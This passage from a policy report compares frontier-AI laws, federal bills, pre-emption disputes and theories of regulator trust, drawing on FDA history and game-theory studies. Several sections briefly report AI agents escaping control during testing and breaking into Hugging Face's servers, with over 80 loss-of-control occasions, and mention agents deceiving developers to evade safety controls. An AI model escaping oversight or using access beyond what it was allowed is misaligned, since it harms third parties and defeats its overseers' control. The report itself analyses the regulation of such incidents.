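California relies heavily on developers' own reports to detect breaches. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), loss of control counts as such an incident if it results in death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody, the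 incident might not qualify unless the agent had also deceived its developer to get around safety controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI itself asked the state to require monitoring for this kind of conduct during training and testing.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Private citizens cannot sue over a breach, and no official can use the law to shut a model down.

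According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same design, with published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. SB 315 adds outside audits. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Enforcement so far

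Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the AI Office began, in late August, by sending two sets of formal requests for information. One set, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that sends false or incomplete information risks a fine, and the Office can evaluate the model itself if the company's answers are insufficient.

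The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office had found the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, possibly because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. By early December the Office had apparently not fined anyone under these powers.

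On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), his two claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community. He wants the court to change OpenAI's practices, take any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a $2,500 penalty for each violation, but he did not ask for the penalties in SB 53.

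OpenAI replied that California's suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. If Bonta wins, a company's voluntary promises will carry more legal weight than they seem to. A company may be free to drop a precaution, but it can still get into legal trouble for falsely claiming to take one. That gives it a reason to be honest about its safeguards, but also to say less about them.

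The case also shows how much officials depend on the companies for information. OpenAI itself is the source of the complaint's figure of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company for more information, but said when it sued that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

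### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a scheme for examining new frontier models. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. Three months later, the scheme's terms were still secret, so outsiders could not tell what a participating company had agreed to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates asked the President to publish the terms in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

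The White House accord of 29 September is public but only a page long. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it asks each company for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the results. The accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Signatories could therefore choose demanding or lenient auditors and still say they had kept their word. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for its measures to become law later.

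### The proposals

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the House in July. The bill divides developers by size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to undergo a yearly audit and write a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would have to hire a licensed independent verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

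The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

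Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft sets the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. A judge would protect companies better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but the process would be somewhat slower. According to California's complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but the department would first have to discover the danger and gather evidence. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has come near the thresholds. The power could still be useful, since both texts concern risks that have yet to materialise.

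The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from endless delay, but a shortage of examiners could allow models to be released before the NSA finishes examining them.

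Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposes the most federal control. Her National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a charter to operate, as national banks do. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and inspectors could shut them down. The proposal is only a framework so far and does not define "AI company".

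California may also go beyond SB 53. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts, who propose that the state set baseline safety standards and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Random Lengths News reports that the recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. These powers would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January.

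| Instrument | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Sanction | Can a model be stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The law, with some choice of methods for the company | EU AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes, in the EU market |
| SB 53 (in force) | The company | California officials, mainly from company reports | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 (enacted) | The company | State officials; outside auditors too under SB 315 | Civil penalties | No |
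| Order of 2 June (voluntary) | Federal agencies, for companies that take part | Federal agencies | None | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | An auditor the company chooses | None | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The company, above a federal minimum | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a stop order | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |
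| SAFE AI Act (outline) | The company, under federal requirements | Government and outside reviewers | Civil penalties | Yes, in an emergency |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA, model by model | The NSA | No permission to release | Yes, before release |
| Anthropic's draft (private) | The company | Registered outside evaluators | Court order | Yes, by a federal judge |
| National AI Charter Act (framework) | The federal government | A new federal authority | Civil penalties or refusal of a charter | Yes, by inspectors |
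| California's recommendations | The state | Independent verifiers | Left to legislators | Yes, by the state |

### Fixed fines and shares of turnover

The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or about 13 minutes of sales for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion for the same company, or about 11 days of sales. California would have to prove 1,200 violations and win the maximum fine for each to reach that sum. If the company's revenue doubled, the European maximum would double too, but California's would not change.

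Suppose the company can earn an extra $400 million by releasing a model before it has finished the required tests. A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the state were certain to catch it. A $1.2 billion fine would make the early release unprofitable if the chance of having to pay was more than one in three.

Daily fines narrow the gap for breaches that continue. At the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum of $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a new AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 a day. At that maximum, the same violation would cost about $91 million. But a company can release a dangerous model in an afternoon, so a daily fine may have little time to accumulate.

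Turnover is a poor guide to danger, since a developer with few customers but rich investors can build a powerful model. The AI Act's alternative maximum of €15 million only partly addresses this. ChatGPT now falls under the stricter tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law, which allows fines of up to 6% of global revenue for failures such as leaving illegal content online. That is twice the share of revenue the company risks under the AI Act for neglecting a catastrophic risk. In July the Commission used the Digital Services Act to fine the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports.

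### Who writes the standard

Who decides what counts as safe enough matters more than fines or stop orders. Under SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, a company breaks the law by falling short of its own framework. Suppose one company promises eight weeks of tests and stops after seven, while another promises two weeks and completes them. Only the first company has broken its framework, though it tested more than three times as long. The first company's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next time.

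Such laws also do little about the race between companies. In the example of two firms choosing between Careful and Fast, both could write Fast into their frameworks and still comply. The laws do provide some assurance, because a company can read its rival's framework and know that the rival risks a penalty for ignoring it, at least until the rival changes the text.

Companies bring expertise and speed to writing the standards. Letting them do so under SB 53 also means they can try different methods in public, and officials can later make the best of these the minimum for everyone.

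The FRONTIER Act tries to combine the two approaches. The government would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, but only the very largest developers would have an independent verifier judge whether their safety practices were good enough. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* also points out this division. The verifier would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which depends on numbers that nobody has. If a verifier compared expected values, a model worth $50 billion to the public would pass with a 4% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and fail with a 6% chance, but no existing test can tell a model with a 4% chance from one with a 6% chance.

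Gottheimer's bill, Jayapal's framework and California's recommendations would all give government the final say. That would set a common minimum that a company could not lower by rewriting its own policy. It would also make safety depend much more on the competence of a few officials. An agency without good examiners could delay a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and the dangerous model's developer could then cite that approval when something went wrong.

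### The dispute over pre-emption

State laws matter so much because Congress has not acted, but the Trump administration has tried to limit them. In December 2025 the President signed an executive order against varying state laws, which The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so the administration needs Congress to do so. Its legislative framework asks Congress to override state AI laws and not to create a new regulatory body, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

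Supporters of pre-emption have a practical point. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so if states set different training requirements, the strictest state could end up deciding for everyone. California legislators would then set policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out. But the burden of complying with several states' rules is still small, because California, New York and Illinois passed very similar laws. It would grow if California adopted its own binding standards and other states chose different ones.

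Opponents mainly fear that Congress will replace state protections with something weaker. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed that clause. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he told Roll Call.

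The version introduced in July is narrower, but its sponsor's summary doesn't include an expiry date. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, so a suit like Bonta's, which relies on unfair competition and nuisance, would probably survive. The bill would probably block California's plan for compulsory independent testing. Its effect on a state shutdown power is harder to predict, because the summary doesn't list that among the forbidden subjects.

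A federal law can instead set a minimum and let states demand more. Jacobs and her colleagues took this approach in the SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, the Republican among them, wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Trahan is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and she may proceed without him.

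A federal minimum is the safer choice while the federal standard is untested, because states can add stricter rules if the standard proves weak. The case for overriding state law would be stronger if Congress had already passed a demanding standard and created an agency able to enforce it. Pre-emption now would remove existing state laws before federal enforcement has begun.

### What the new Congress can change

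In November the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over in January 2027, when every bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse. The FRONTIER Act, which went to committee in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), will then have to be reintroduced.

The majorities let Democrats choose which bills get hearings and votes, but Democrats can't enact bills alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there are openings for bipartisan bills, but their scope and timing are uncertain.

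Some Republicans do want binding rules. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a duty to design models to prevent catastrophe. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state laws. The parties could plausibly agree to a bargain in which Democrats get federal powers and Republicans get pre-emption, but Democrats who prefer a federal minimum would have to give up that recent demand.

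Without any new law, majorities in Congress can order companies to produce documents and executives to testify. These investigations could uncover internal records that outsiders lack, or incidents that companies never disclosed. Congress cannot fine a company over the findings, but it can publish them, and prosecutors can use them.

Democrats have not settled who would lead this work. The incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. States may move sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and they won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general could sue under their states' existing consumer laws, as Bonta did under California's, without waiting for Congress.

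## What makes a regulator trustworthy

The FRONTIER Act would let one official, the Commerce Secretary, decide whether a model is dangerous enough to suspend. Gottheimer's bill would leave a similar judgment to examiners at the NSA. Congress can require deadlines, hearings and appeals, but no statute can guarantee that these officials will judge well. "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust," according to a lecture text from the University of Cambridge. Because a regulator of frontier AI comes with no such guarantee, people have to decide how far to rely on it and what evidence should persuade them.

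### Trust, and what deserves it

Philosophers still disagree about what trust is (*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but a definition from management research suits regulators well. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important, and will rely on them even without being able to monitor or control them. A hospital that installs an AI system because a regulator has approved it trusts the regulator in this sense, since the hospital has something to lose and hasn't tested the system itself.

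Trust is different from both cooperation and predictability. A company may hand over its test results because it fears a fine, without trusting the agency. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His employees can predict what he will do, so they tell him nothing. An agency that always sides with industry is also predictable, but that doesn't make it trustworthy.

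Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability (skill in a particular area), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, for reasons other than profit) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). All three come in degrees, and a serious lack of any of them can undermine trust. The scheme describes relationships between two people at work, such as a mentor and a junior colleague, so it needs some adjustment to fit a public agency.

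The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the British Parliament, that more trust is "not an intelligent aim in this life". Her example is Bernard Madoff, whose clients lost their savings by trusting him too much. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else. To do that, they need some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters", as she is quoted in *O'Neill 1*, a case study of her work from REF, Britain's assessment of university research. If she is right, a campaign to raise confidence in an AI regulator would do harm unless the regulator deserved that confidence.

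The political theorist Russell Hardin explained trust as "encapsulated interest." On his account, which InterPARES Trust quotes from his 2002 book, one person trusts another because she thinks he wants their relationship to continue and so has his own reason to take her interests seriously. Laurence Becker objects that trust of this kind is really just knowledge or power, though Farrell, who cites the objection in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks Becker oversimplifies. Even if Becker is right, the idea is useful to legislators, because they can change an official's interests more easily than her character.

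Hardin concluded that most citizens of large modern societies cannot trust their government because they know too little about officials' interests. Faulkner disagrees in *Finding Trust in Government* (2018). He distinguishes predictive trust, the belief that someone will do something, from affective trust, the expectation that they will do it because someone is relying on them. Friends owe each other affective trust, but an official who changed a decision because a particular citizen was relying on her would be corrupt. Citizens should therefore want only predictive trust in government, and they can have grounds for it without knowing officials' private interests.

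### Four tests

Faulkner's point changes what benevolence should mean in a regulator. A mentor should care about the junior colleague he advises, but an inspector who grows fond of the company she inspects has a problem. She should care about everyone the rules protect, though she will never meet most of them and the people she does meet will mostly work for the company. Independence therefore replaces benevolence as the test. An independent agency would reach the same decision if a different company, or a friend of the president, had submitted the same evidence.

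A regulator's competence depends on its ability, which Mayer and colleagues stress is specific to a domain. An agency with an excellent record in inspecting factories could be unable to assess a new AI model. The best evidence of competence is that the agency's examiners find dangers the company missed or hid. Outsiders could test this directly by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the examiners notice it.

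Integrity is harder to observe from outside. Mayer and colleagues think that people judge it partly by whether someone's actions match their words, which nobody can check if the agency works in secret. A regulator should therefore publish what it tested, what it decided and why, except where this would help attackers, and let someone else examine what it withholds. The White House's testing scheme did not meet this standard, however good its staff, because its terms were still secret after three months.

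Reliability matters most when a decision is unpleasant. An agency can fine a hundred small firms and still give way when the largest company in the industry threatens to sue or move abroad. It should be ready to act against a powerful firm, and the only good evidence that it is ready is a case in which it did so even though doing so hurt the agency. It should also be ready to clear an unpopular company that is innocent, because an agency that punishes the innocent to look tough is no more reliable than one that lets the guilty go.

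An agency can meet some of these criteria but not others. Its officials may be honest but approve a dangerous model because they don't understand it. They may also understand the danger and approve the model anyway because they hope to work for its developer.

### How the FDA earned its name

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Hinton wants governments to imitate for AI, owes much of its reputation to keeping a drug off the market in the early 1960s. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter covers the case in his history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010).

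In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey and her colleagues objected because they thought Merrell's evidence of safety was incomplete. Each time the company sent more evidence, the 60 days began again.

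Merrell's representatives telephoned, visited and complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she asked the company to show that the drug was safe during pregnancy. Merrell had no good evidence that it was. Late in 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. Merrell gave up its American application in March 1962. Worldwide, the drug had harmed about 10,000 babies.

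Few Americans knew about any of this until July 1962, when the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. President Kennedy gave her a medal within weeks. A Senate drug bill had been struggling, but in October Congress passed a stronger law that ended approval by default and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

Carpenter argues that the FDA's reputation gave it power that no statute could confer. Doctors, scientists, legislators and drug companies all came to expect rigour from it. A company that expects a respected agency to refuse a weak application will run better trials before applying and hesitate to attack the agency in public. He also shows that Kelsey joined an office that was already sceptical, contrary to the legend of her as a lone heroine. Its reviewers had begun in the 1950s to ask for evidence that drugs worked, before the law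 required it.

Her decision passes the tests well. She and her colleagues saw what was missing from the evidence, they did not give way to the company, and later events let everyone check their judgment. But the agency's oversight had been much weaker before the approval stage. Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug, about 20,000 patients took it, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States. An AI regulator that examined models only when they were about to be released would likewise miss harm from their earlier use.

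The FDA's new caution also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing or late drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. Others pointed out that British patients were getting many medicines years earlier. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. The law's defenders reply that new drugs became scarcer in other countries too, so the law can't explain the whole decline. Still, it is hard to dismiss the criticism that an agency that became famous for refusing drugs has a reason to keep refusing them.

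The episode supports the hope that people will come to trust a regulator that deserves it. But Americans could see what Kelsey had prevented only because other countries had approved the drug. If an AI regulator stopped a catastrophe that would have struck every country at once, people couldn't look to another country to see what the regulator had prevented, and the company could say the danger had never been real.

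### When trust goes wrong

People trusted the FDA in 1962, and it was fairly trustworthy, whereas Madoff's clients trusted a regulator that had not earned it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined or investigated his firm several times before it collapsed in December 2008, and he cited those examinations to reassure doubtful investors. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the commission had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992, but its staff had never taken the basic step of checking with an outside party whether his trades had happened. Clients who trusted the SEC were worse off than if it had never examined the firm, because its examinations made the fraud seem safe. The SEC was incompetent at this task, though it may have done other work well.

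Britain's Ministry of Agriculture was unreliable and eventually became widely distrusted. It had to promote farming and protect people from dangerous food. For years, officials and ministers assured the public that beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, was safe to eat. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. A public inquiry later found that the government had not lied, but had reassured the public too much because it was so anxious to prevent alarm. People were right to withdraw their trust. In 2000 the government gave responsibility for food safety to a new agency with no duty to promote farming.

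People can also distrust officials who are right. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested in *The Lancet* that the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, might be linked to autism. Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines reviewed the evidence and found no support for a link, and large studies later agreed. But the share of two-year-olds in England vaccinated with MMR fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and measles returned. Most parents still relied on the official advice, but even a partial loss of trust was enough to do harm. Memories of BSE may have contributed, by leading parents to distrust one official body because of another's failures.

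### A game with three players

A larger fine deters a company only if a regulator imposes it. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) use a game to study when regulators would enforce the rules. The game has three populations: users, who adopt or refuse an AI system; developers, who make the system safe or unsafe; and regulators, who enforce the rules or cut corners. The regulators may be private audit firms that work for the government and have their own profits to consider. Over time, members of each population copy peers who are doing better.

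In one set of simulations, a user gains 4 from a safe system and nothing by refusing. An unsafe system gives the user 4 × ε, where ε is positive if the system is still worth having and negative if it does more harm than good. The developer earns 4 if the user adopts, pays 0.5 to make the system safe, and loses 1.5 if the regulator catches it selling an unsafe one. The regulator receives 4 in funding when the user adopts, but enforcement costs it 0.5 and punishing a developer costs another 0.5. These are the regulator's payoffs when it meets a user who is willing to adopt:

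| Developer | Regulator | Basic game | With a reward of 2 for each catch | With users who check the regulator's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Cuts corners | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Cuts corners | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the basic game, the regulator always does better by cutting corners, so developers have no reason to pay for safety. Users adopt the unsafe systems if ε is positive and refuse them if it is negative. Raising the developer's penalty from 1.5 to 150 would change nothing, because no regulator would impose it.

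One remedy is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers. With a reward of 2, a regulator that meets an unsafe developer earns 5 by enforcing and 4 by cutting corners. But when it meets a safe developer, enforcing still leaves it 0.5 worse off than cutting corners. Regulators therefore do better by enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once fewer are, regulators start cutting corners, unsafe developers return, and the cycle repeats. The scheme rewards regulators for catching offenders but not for preventing offences. In the simulations with low enforcement costs, it led to some safety and trust if unsafe AI was still useful. But if unsafe AI was harmful, which is when the public most needs regulation, users never came to trust any system.

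The other remedy depends on users who know the regulator's record and refuse to adopt anything that a lax regulator has approved. A lax regulator then loses its funding, so a regulator dealing with a safe developer gets a payoff of 3.5 if it enforces the rules and nothing if it cuts corners. This gives it a reason to keep enforcing even when every developer is safe. The arrangement fits Hardin's view of trustworthiness, since the regulator looks after users' interests because it needs their continued custom. When enforcement costs were low, this remedy worked whether unsafe AI was useful or harmful to users.

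A regulator may stop checking developers when enforcement is expensive. If enforcement costs 5 in the model, a regulator that checks a safe developer loses 1 even if the user adopts the system, so it stops checking. Discerning users then adopt nothing, which can leave them worse off than trusting users if an unsafe system would still have been useful. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, because examiners must compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to evaluate models and subsidise outside organisations that do it well.

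The remedy also requires users to know the regulator's record, and in the game they always do. If they notice a lax regulator only some of the time, and developers are safe, the regulator does better by enforcing when the chance of being noticed is greater than the cost of enforcement divided by its funding. A regulator whose work is more expensive therefore has to be watched more closely. With funding of 4, the chance must be above one in eight if enforcement costs 0.5, and above three in four if it costs 3.

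Two other assumptions limit how well the game applies to a national AI agency. In the game, the regulator's income depends on people adopting AI, which gives it a reason to please users but also to want the product to sell. It also assumes that only users are at risk and that they can protect themselves by refusing to use AI, whereas Hugging Face could not refuse the agents that attacked it. If users care only about their own safety, they will reward a regulator for preventing bad advice but not for preventing attacks on strangers. Voters and legislators would have to press the regulator to protect bystanders.

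### Checking again and again

A real user deals with the same system many times and can check it now and then. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats trust as checking less often. In the game, some users always adopt, some never do, and some check every time. Others check until they have seen three safe results in a row, and then check only a quarter of the time. The regulator appears only as a fixed penalty for unsafe developers.

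With these numbers, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round from each user who adopts. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, because safety costs 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.1. But a user who checks leaves after the first bad result, so the unsafe developer averages 0.39 a round from that user over ten rounds. If everyone else adopts without checking, safety becomes more profitable once about one user in nine checks, so a small share of vigilant users can protect the rest.

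Each user would rather leave the checking to others. When checks cost little in the simulations, all developers soon made their systems safe, even though the penalty alone was far too small to make them do so. When each check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, a quarter of what a safe system was worth, most users at first adopted AI without checking. Developers took advantage, and users then abandoned AI. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe, widely used AI requires both a penalty larger than the cost of safety and checks that don't cost users too much.

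The cost at which safety collapses depends on how players learn. When the researchers replaced copying with trial and error, players who learned slowly and experimented often stayed fairly safe even at a cost of 2, with 56% of developers still making safe systems. Players who learned faster had abandoned safety by a cost of 1.5. Nobody knows which kind of learning, if either, resembles the real market.

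In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the three-population game. Either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three roles of user, developer and regulator, with instructions that included the payoffs. In single games, GPT-4o's players became more trusting and more compliant when users could see the regulator's reputation. Mistral's players did the opposite, with users refusing, developers making unsafe systems and regulators cutting corners. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first but gradually stopped, while cooperation among Mistral's players fell and then recovered.

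This experiment is poor evidence about how people would behave, because changing the model reversed the result. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed a low opinion of regulators from their training text, but trouble with the arithmetic could also explain the result. The experiment is better evidence against letting such models advise on regulation, though both models are now old.

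The mathematical games are more useful because anyone can trace a result to the assumption that produced it. They can show that a plan defeats itself, as when a reward for catching offenders disappears once there are no offenders left to catch. But the researchers chose the payoffs and did not test them against the record of a real regulator, so the games cannot show how much an agency's staff care about money or how many people would read its reports.

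### Why a regulator might need public trust

The first argument that a regulator needs public trust is political. The FDA gained new powers in 1962 because voters admired what it had done and legislators could see this. But people can support a regulator without trusting it in O'Neill's sense. They may think poorly of officials and still back them if they think worse of the companies.

Trust may also help with compliance. Faulkner cites the political theorist Patti Lenard, who argues that democratic institutions need most people to obey the rules more or less voluntarily, since no state can watch everyone. This argument applies well to taxes or vaccines but less well to frontier AI, where an agency has only a handful of companies to watch and can compel them to comply. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate under threat without trust. But threats don't easily produce information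 that officials didn't know to ask for. A company that expects officials to leak its secrets, or to use its admissions against a political enemy, will answer only the exact question asked.

The agency also has to trust the company. Faulkner describes research by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai on Australian nursing homes, where quality standards undermined the care they were supposed to protect. Some people begin to cheat when inspectors treat them as cheats. Braithwaite proposes a "regulatory pyramid", in which the regulator starts by trusting and moves to harsher measures when someone abuses that trust. This works much better for routine faults that a company reports itself than for irreversible dangers, where the first abuse of trust could cause a catastrophe.

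The argument is strongest for whistleblowers. An engineer who reports that her employer has hidden a dangerous test result could lose her career, so she is vulnerable in the sense that Mayer and colleagues describe. Even if the law forbids the company to punish her, she will keep quiet if she expects the agency to reveal her name, misunderstand her evidence or ignore it. The regulator may then never learn of the danger.

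A regulator needs trust from different people for different reasons. Engineers need to believe that it will protect them, and companies need to believe that it will treat them fairly. The wider public's trust matters mainly when the regulator needs money, new powers or support in a dispute. A regulator could therefore do much of its daily work with only modest public trust, as long as the people who deal with it directly have good reason to rely on it.

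### The case for distrust

Many political thinkers regard distrust of officials as a safeguard. Warren's *Introduction* to a book on democracy and trust recounts that liberal democracy grew out of distrust of traditional political and religious authorities, and that more democracy has meant more oversight of those in power. Hardin's *Trust* traces the same suspicion of government to David Hume and James Madison. On this view, the public should distrust an AI regulator from the start, assuming that its officials will be lazy, timid or too close to industry and making them prove otherwise.

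The games support half of this. Users who trust everyone get corrupt regulators and unsafe systems, because nobody loses anything by failing them. But users who distrust everyone do no better. If they refuse every system whatever the regulator does, a regulator that enforces the rules gains nothing for its effort, so it too cuts corners. Distrust improves a regulator only if people would trust one that did well, so well-informed distrust is much the same as O'Neill's well-placed trust.

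Distrust can also be reasonable without being detailed. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) recommends policies that make institutions more trustworthy and reliably signal this to the public, and argues that distrust is warranted towards institutions that don't adopt them. This applies particularly to people from groups that have suffered oppression. Someone whose community officials have neglected can reasonably want stronger evidence that a regulator is trustworthy than other people do.

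Most people will never read an AI agency's test reports, so they depend on others to do it for them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds such people to the three-population game as commentators, who can investigate developers and regulators and tell users what they find. The commentators must also be willing to investigate and worth believing. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argues that an audit should affect trust only if it is done well enough to reveal who is trustworthy and who isn't.

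Anyone who checks a regulator may need checking too, but a regulator can make each check easier. Alalawi and colleagues propose that regulators register the experiments they plan to run on a model before running them, and later explain how they responded to unexpected results. They also want a public register of which evaluations apply to which models. A journalist or a rival laboratory could then see whether the agency had tested for the right danger, and whether it had quietly dropped a test that the company was likely to fail.

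## How a regulator can check what companies tell it

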